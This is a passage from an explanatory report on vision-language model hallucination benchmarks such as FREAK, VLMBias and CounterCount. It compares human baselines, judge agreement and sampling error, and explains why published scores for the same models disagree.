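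If we treat the negated questions as a fair second form of POPE, its limit is √0.36, or 0.60, yet its correlation with human grading is 0.96. Both can hold because the people graded replies to the original questions, so any answer bias affected the automatic and human scores alike. The 0.96 shows that the program marks replies much as people would, but not that POPE predicts how often a model will hallucinate elsewhere. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* tested whether POPE predicts this, using questions mostly about absent objects that the scene suggests. The model with the lowest error on POPE trailed the best model by 3 to 21 points on average, depending on the source of the images.

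Yan and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement of OpenCHAIR (0.68) and MMHal-Bench (0.75) to their scoring methods. OpenCHAIR checks only for false objects, while MMHal-Bench's judge has to grade degrees of hallucination.

A correlation across models can hide errors on single replies, so some tests also report how often the judge and a person give the same verdict. On PVFH-Bench, the main judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, agreed with people on 95.5% of the sampled replies. The people gave their verdicts without seeing the judge's.

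For FREAK, Yin and colleagues compared the verdicts of the judge, GPT-5-mini, with human verdicts on 100 to 114 free answers from each of 13 models. On average, the judge and the humans agreed on 91.1% of answers when usual answers and other errors counted as separate categories, and on 95.0% when answers were marked only right or wrong. For o3, the figures were 86.5% and 94.2%. The judge sometimes puts a wrong answer in the wrong category, so FREAK's bias rates on free answers are somewhat less certain than its accuracies.

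### Human baselines: individuals and majorities

Test builders compare models with people to show that the pictures are clear. People scored 86.71% on FREAK and 97.5% on CounterCount's edited pictures, but the two teams calculated these scores differently.

For FREAK, 100 undergraduates each answered 17 to 19 questions, with one or two students per question. Yin and colleagues warned both the students and the models that the images might be counter-intuitive. The students' accuracy of 86.71% is an average over individual answers. They gave the usual but wrong answer 6.95% of the time, so about half of their errors were the kind the test tries to provoke in models.

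For CounterCount, Alzahrani and colleagues had 25 people answer the question about each picture and took the most common answer. To screen out careless people, they first required everyone to score at least 87.5% on a trial. Each picture stayed on screen for at most 25 seconds.

Majority voting alone can raise a baseline a long way. Suppose each person answers correctly with probability p, independently of the others. Three people reach a correct majority if all three are right or exactly two are:

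p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.867, as on FREAK, this is 0.652 + 0.300 = 0.952. Larger groups do even better:

| People voting on each question | Correct majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% |
| 3 | 95.2% |
| 5 | 98.1% |
| 25 | More than 99.99% |

In practice, people's errors aren't independent, because some pictures mislead nearly everyone. Voting removes scattered errors but keeps those that most people share. Suppose 95 of 100 pictures are clear and five are confusing, and each person is right 90% of the time on the clear ones and 30% of the time on the confusing ones. Individuals then average 87%. A vote of 25 people gets practically all of the clear pictures right and almost none of the confusing ones, for a score of about 95%.

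CounterCount's 97.5% therefore means that the majority answer was wrong for about 14 of the 554 edited pictures. This is good evidence that nearly all the pictures are clear, but it doesn't show how often one person makes a mistake. The gap of almost 11 points between the two baselines could come from voting, the screening of participants or FREAK's harder questions.

The difference matters most when a model comes close to the human score. If individuals scored 87% on CounterCount's edited pictures, Gemma-4-31B's 64.6% would be 22 points behind them instead of 33. The average model, at 49.5%, would still be far behind. Using each model's most common answer over 25 runs would make the comparison more even but probably wouldn't raise the models' scores much, because a model that answers "four" in 70% of its runs would almost always get "four" as its final answer.

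The trial also makes it harder to interpret the finding that a warning about altered pictures hardly helped people. Six of its ten pictures were edited, including a three-legged cat and a three-winged pigeon. Even people who never saw the written warning had therefore learned to expect strange counts, but the models without the warning had not. Testing people who had qualified only on ordinary pictures would show how often an unprepared person overlooks the edit.

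## Explaining why two tests disagree about the same model

The human baselines for FREAK and CounterCount differ partly because the two teams calculated them differently. Published model scores often differ for similarly ordinary reasons, though the gaps can be much larger. Most of these gaps can be explained with eight checks.

### Eight checks, in order

1. Metric. Find each score in its original table and see what it counts, such as single questions or question pairs.
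2. Chance level. Random guessing gets 50% on yes/no questions, 25% with four options and close to nothing when the model has to supply a number.
3. Model version and settings. Compare dates, reasoning modes, tools and prompts. On ReactBench, the test by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-4B averages 3.0 points more than Qwen3.5-9B with standard prompting and 3.6 points less when both reason step by step.
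4. Wording. See whether the question is neutral or takes something false for granted, which cost models 34 points on average in PVFH-Bench.
5. Direction of the prior. Work out how often the usual answer is the right one. In VLMBias, o4-mini got 90.40% of the original illusions right and 12.12% of the altered ones.
6. Selection of images. Find out whether the builders kept pictures because a model failed on them, and whether that model is one of those being compared.
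7. Labels. Look for an audit of the answer key. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes scores 95%.
8. Sampling error. Calculate how much the score could change with a different set of pictures of the same kind.

Checking the metric and the chance level takes a few minutes and sometimes removes the whole gap. Sampling error comes last because a margin of error doesn't help compare two scores that measure different things. If a large gap remains after all eight checks, the tests probably require different abilities.

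### How large a gap chance can produce

For a score p on n independent questions, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

CounterCount has 554 edited pictures, which Alzahrani and colleagues made from 449 normal ones. For a model that gets 49.5% of the edited pictures right, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.495 × 0.505 / 554), or about 4 points either way. The true margin is slightly larger because some edited pictures share an original and so aren't fully independent. Averaging 16 models doesn't shrink the margin to a quarter, because all 16 saw the same pictures and an unusually hard set would lower every score.

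Repeated pictures matter more in VLMBias, which shows each of its 464 distinct pictures at three sizes and with two wordings of the question, for 2,784 answers per model. If those answers were independent, a score of 20% would have a margin of error of 1.5 points. But a model that misses an animal's fifth leg at one size will usually miss it at the others, and counting each picture once raises the margin to 3.6 points. The overall score also weights seven subjects equally, although one has only 28 distinct pictures. Allowing for that as well, o4-mini's score of 20.25% has a margin of about 3.5 points, so its 1.75-point lead over o3 is weak evidence that it is better.

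Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini five times on the same pictures and got a mean of 19.54% with a standard deviation of 0.68. The small spread shows that the model answers consistently about these pictures, but repeating the test doesn't measure how it would do on other flags and animals.

Two models can be compared more precisely when they answer the same questions, because only the questions that exactly one of them gets right affect the gap. On CounterCount's edited pictures, Gemma-4-31B got about 358 right and Qwen3.8-27B about 344, a lead of 2.5 points. If exactly one of them was right on 100 pictures, Gemma on 57 and Qwen on 43, the margin of error on the difference would be 3.5 points, and the lead could easily be chance. If exactly one was right on only 40 pictures, Gemma on 27 and Qwen on 13, the margin would be 2.2 points, and the lead would probably be real. The overall scores are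 the same in both cases, so a reader needs the answers to individual questions to tell which case applies.

### GPT-4V on HallusionBench: 31.4% or 62.28%

Two later papers give different scores for GPT-4V on HallusionBench. Vo and colleagues list 31.4% in a table comparing their test with earlier ones, while Yin and colleagues list 62.28% in a similar table. Neither table names the metric.

The 31.4% is easy to trace. Guan and colleagues report 31.42% as GPT-4V's paired accuracy, with people grading the answers.

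The 62.28% doesn't appear in their results. The closest figure is 65.28%, GPT-4V's accuracy over all 1,129 questions with GPT-4 as the judge, which differs by one digit. No whole number of correct answers out of 1,129 gives 62.28% (703 would be 62.27% and 704 would be 62.36%), and the same is true of the 346 figures and the 455 question pairs. A later run on a different selection of questions could still have produced the number, but a copying error is the simpler explanation.

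After the correction, the two papers cite 31.42% and 65.28% for the same model on the same test. These scores don't conflict. Most of the remaining gap comes from the metric, and a little comes from the grader, since people marked 67.58% of all the answers correct.

GPT-4V's accuracy on questions about edited images is a better figure to compare with a counterfactual test than either of these numbers. Guan and colleagues call these questions hard and report accuracy on them separately from the easy ones. GPT-4V answered 38.37% of the hard questions correctly, compared with 79.56% of the easy ones.

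### Three counting tests: 17%, 15% and 50%

VLMBias, the counting part of PriVE-Bench, and CounterCount all show models images of familiar things with an unusual number of parts. Their published averages suggest that two of the tests agree and the third is much easier.

| | VLMBias | PriVE-Bench, counting | CounterCount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on altered pictures | 17.05% | 15.1% | 49.5% |
| Models | Mean of five from 2025 | GPT-5 | Mean of 16, the newest from summer 2026 |
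| Answer format | A number, with yes/no for illusions | Yes/no, multiple choice and open | Four options |
| Size of counts | From three legs to whole sets of chess pieces | Visible parts or objects, such as wings | Mostly small |
| Usual fact stated in the prompt | No | Yes | No |

The close match between the first two scores is partly a coincidence. GPT-5 scored 30.72% on VLMBias, twice its counting score on PriVE-Bench. Leaving out the yes/no illusions lowers its VLMBias average to 27.8%. Most of the remaining gap comes from chess pieces, where GPT-5 scored 84.72%. Leaving those out also lowers the average to 16.4%, almost the same as on PriVE-Bench.

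That is better evidence of agreement than the headline scores, but the tests' conditions still differ. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-5 with little or no reasoning and reminded it of the usual fact, while VLMBias used default settings and neutral questions. Reasoning may explain the chess result, since the other reasoning models also did best there.

GPT-5's VLMBias score for game boards may also be wrong. It is 18.15%, the same as the score for patterned grids, but no whole number of correct answers out of the 168 about boards gives that percentage. For the grids, 61 correct answers out of 336 does, so someone may have copied the grid score into the board column. Without the boards, GPT-5 averages 15.9% on the remaining four subjects, so the comparison with PriVE-Bench still holds.

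The answer format explains little of CounterCount's higher score. When the 16 models had to complete a sentence with the number instead of choosing an option, their mean accuracy on the edited pictures fell only from 49.5% to 46.8%. The standard correction for chance with four options lowers 49.5% to 33%, far below the 46.8% the models achieved without options. The models seldom guessed at random, so the correction understates their accuracy.

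The size of the counts matters more, because models in CounterCount did worse as the counts grew. VLMBias asks about full chessboards, 19-line Go boards and flags with many stars or stripes, so we would expect a low average on those subjects. But large counts can't explain why the five models got only 2.12% of its altered animals right, since those animals have only three or five legs.

The type of edit cannot explain the disagreement either. In CounterCount, removing a part misled models about twice as often as adding one, yet all the VLMBias animals have a leg added, which should make them easier. But the additions differ in size, and a larger one may be easier to notice. VLMBias always adds a single leg, while CounterCount includes a cat with two extra tails and a giraffe with four extra heads.

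The subject of the pictures may be the most important difference. The same 16 models, answering the same kind of question, were right on 20% of CounterCount's edited pictures of insects and other bugs, 29% of its mythical creatures, 78% of its flags and food, and 82% of its houses. They would have averaged about 25% on a test split evenly between bugs and mythical creatures, and 80% on one split evenly between flags and houses. Test builders could therefore honestly produce either score with the same models, prompt and scoring rule.

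Newer models probably account for some of the gap too, but these results can't show how much because VLMBias and CounterCount have no models in common. A later release didn't guarantee improvement within VLMBias, where Grok-4 scored 17.71%, close to the mean of the five older models. Running Sonnet 5 on the 91 VLMBias animals would be an inexpensive way to find out more.

CounterCount and PriVE-Bench offer a better comparison because both tested Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B. The models' age therefore can't explain any difference between the two tests in those models' counting scores. To isolate the effect of reminding the models of the usual fact, someone would still have to show them the PriVE-Bench pictures with a neutral question.

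### From 89% to 20% on edited and generated pictures

The widest gaps between scores appear when papers compare their new test with earlier ones. Vo and colleagues list the best score they found for each of five tests, and nearly every score comes from a different model.

| Test | Model | Score | Counterfactual images | Main question type | Biased statement in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
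| VLind-Bench | GPT-4o | 89.4% | 2,576 | Yes/no | Yes |
| PhD, strange pictures | GPT-4o | 81.2% | 750 | Yes/no | Yes |
| ViLP | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 70.0% | 600 | Identification | Yes |
| HallusionBench | GPT-4V | 31.4% | 181 | Yes/no | Yes |
| VLMBias | o4-mini | 20.25% | 1,392 | Counting | No |

VLind-Bench and ViLP, both from 2025, test whether models answer from language priors when a picture contradicts those priors. A typical VLind-Bench picture shows a medieval knight on a motorcycle. In ViLP, the model has to identify something, such as the humped horse that Vo and colleagues criticised.

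Only the top two rows share a model and a question type. Their scores differ by 8.2 points, which is more than the sampling error of about 3 points we would expect if each picture counted once. But the metrics may differ. Yin and colleagues give "~79" for the same PhD pictures, and PhD's own measure is the PhD Index, which is a harmonic mean rather than plain accuracy. A model that was right on about 95% of one half and 68% of the other would have an accuracy of 81.2% and a PhD Index of 0.79. So 81.2% and "~79" could describe the same answers, although the papers don't confirm this.

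The gap between those two tests and VLMBias is harder to explain, because some obvious differences should have the opposite effect. GPT-4o is older than o4-mini, so it should score lower. Vo and colleagues argue that biased statements in the questions make models more likely to answer wrongly, yet the tests with such statements have the higher scores. Yes/no questions can be answered correctly by guessing, but the yes/no version of VLMBias shows how little this helps.

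For every altered picture, Vo and colleagues also asked a yes/no question such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The five models answered 25.11% of these correctly, ranging from 20.63% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 29.61% for o4-mini. They answered all of them correctly for the unaltered pictures. So yes/no questions about altered VLMBias pictures are also hard, and models do far worse on them than they would by guessing.

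VLMBias and PhD give different results partly because "no" is always the right answer for VLMBias's altered pictures, while "yes" is right half the time in PhD. A habit of saying "yes" therefore lowers scores more on the altered pictures. But if GPT-4o's 81.2% on PhD is its plain accuracy, it got at least 62.4% of each half right, even if all its errors fell in one half. GPT-4.1, a later model from the same company, got 26.10% of the VLMBias questions right. The difference in how often "no" is correct can't explain a gap that large on its own.

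The pictures probably account for much of the rest. A model can recognise a knight and a motorcycle separately, since neither looks unusual, but to notice a fifth leg it has to inspect a detail of an animal it already knows. VLind-Bench and PhD used an image generator to draw strange scenes from descriptions, and generators often draw the normal version instead. The scenes that came out right may be those whose strangeness was easiest to draw, and perhaps easiest to see, although at least one PhD picture has a subtler oddity, a die with seven spots. Nobody can confirm this explanation from these scores, because that would require asking one model neutral questions about both sets of pictures.

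GPT-4.1's accuracy on FREAK varies widely with the type of detail tested. It answered 50.25% of the questions about missing or foreign parts correctly, but only 19.45% of the counting questions. Its overall score is 42.01% on FREAK and 13.88% on VLMBias, a gap of 28 points. Comparing only counting questions reduces the gap to about 11 points, since GPT-4.1 averages 8.1% on the six VLMBias subjects other than illusions. FREAK's four-option questions and its warning about uncommon images could explain some of the remaining gap.

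Most of the gap between o4-mini's 71.49% on IllusionVQA and its 20.25% on VLMBias disappears when we compare its scores on similar images. IllusionVQA contains only illusions and similar images, while most of VLMBias is about counting. On the illusions in VLMBias, o4-mini scored 51.26%.

Whether a model's memory of an illusion helps or misleads it explains more of the disagreement. That memory usually helps on IllusionVQA, but it gives the wrong answer for the altered half of the VLMBias illusions. On the originals, which are more like IllusionVQA, o4-mini scored 90.40%, higher than on IllusionVQA. Changing the proportion of originals could move its VLMBias score anywhere from 12% to 90%, and about three originals for every altered figure would produce 71%.

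A fair summary of o4-mini is that it usually gives the right answer about famous illusions but rarely notices when someone has altered one. The 20.25% figure doesn't belong in that summary because it combines results on illusions with results on chess, flags and legs.

### Different levels and different rankings

Tests can disagree about how well models do (their level) but agree about which model is better (their rank). Disagreement about level often doesn't matter to someone choosing between chatbots, but it does matter to someone deciding whether a chatbot is safe enough to read X-rays.

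FREAK and VLMBias differ mainly in how high the same models score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 45.49% on FREAK and 16.02% on VLMBias, GPT-4.1 scored 42.01% and 13.88%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 39.39% and 13.87%. All three scored 25 to 30 points lower on VLMBias, but their order didn't change. This is only weak evidence that the two tests rank models the same way, because GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B are practically tied on VLMBias and three models would fall into the same order by chance one time in six.

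Two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL seem to show a disagreement about rank. With standard prompting, the 72B model beat the 7B model on all four ReactBench tasks:

| Test or task | 72B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| ReactBench, noticing that an object is missing | 55.6% | 47.0% |
| ReactBench, altered attributes | 53.4% | 49.2% |
| ReactBench, differences between two images | 62.1% | 54.0% |
| ReactBench, counting many objects | 63.3% | 58.6% |
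| VLMBias, accuracy | 13.87% | 16.62% |
| VLMBias, usual answers | 67.94% | 52.56% |

The reversal in accuracy may be due to sampling error. The 7B model leads by 2.75 points on VLMBias, but the sampling error on that difference is roughly 4 points if we count each distinct picture once. The 15-point gap in usual answers is too large for sampling error to explain. So the larger model does follow its prior more often on these pictures, but it may not be less accurate. ReactBench has no bias rate, so we can't tell whether the same is true there.

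Real changes in rank can come from how much weight a test gives each subject. GPT-5 got 84.72% of the VLMBias chess questions right, while the small counting model Moondream-2B got 35.07%. On the animal questions, Moondream got 74.36% and GPT-5 got 4.76%. When all seven subjects count equally, Moondream leads overall by 33.27% to 30.72%. If chess counted twice, GPT-5 would lead by 37.5% to 33.5%. Neither order would be wrong, but an overall ranking of these two models mostly reflects how much weight the test gives animals and chess.

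A rank correlation measures how far two orders agree across many models. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0 and opposite orders give −1.

In ReactBench, nine Qwen and InternVL models have scores with standard prompting on all four tasks. Missing objects and altered attributes are the two tasks closest to the other tests of priors. The squared differences between the models' ranks on these two tasks add up to 54, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 324/720, or 0.55. Qwen3.5-27B contributes most to the disagreement because it ranks first on altered attributes and sixth on missing objects. Across all six pairs of tasks, ρ ranges from 0.38 to 0.78.

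With nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so these estimates are rough. But the same team made all four tasks, using the same scoring method and similar question formats, so tests by different teams could easily agree less.

*Shift-Reliance Alignment* offers stronger evidence because it covers far more models. The models' reliance on written text in one naming test predicted their ranking in another, but their reliance on it in a yes/no test did not. Two tests on a similar subject can therefore rank models differently if their tasks differ.

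A correlation between the counterfactual tests would be more useful here, but they share too few models. VLMBias and CounterCount share none, VLMBias and PriVE-Bench share only GPT-5, and CounterCount and PriVE-Bench share four open models. Even with four models, two rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24. None of the three tests includes a model released after the summer of 2026, so they can't be used to rank the newest chatbots. Running the same 15 or 20 current models on all three, with neutral questions and the same reasoning setting, would show whether the tests rank models differently or only give higher or lower scores overall.
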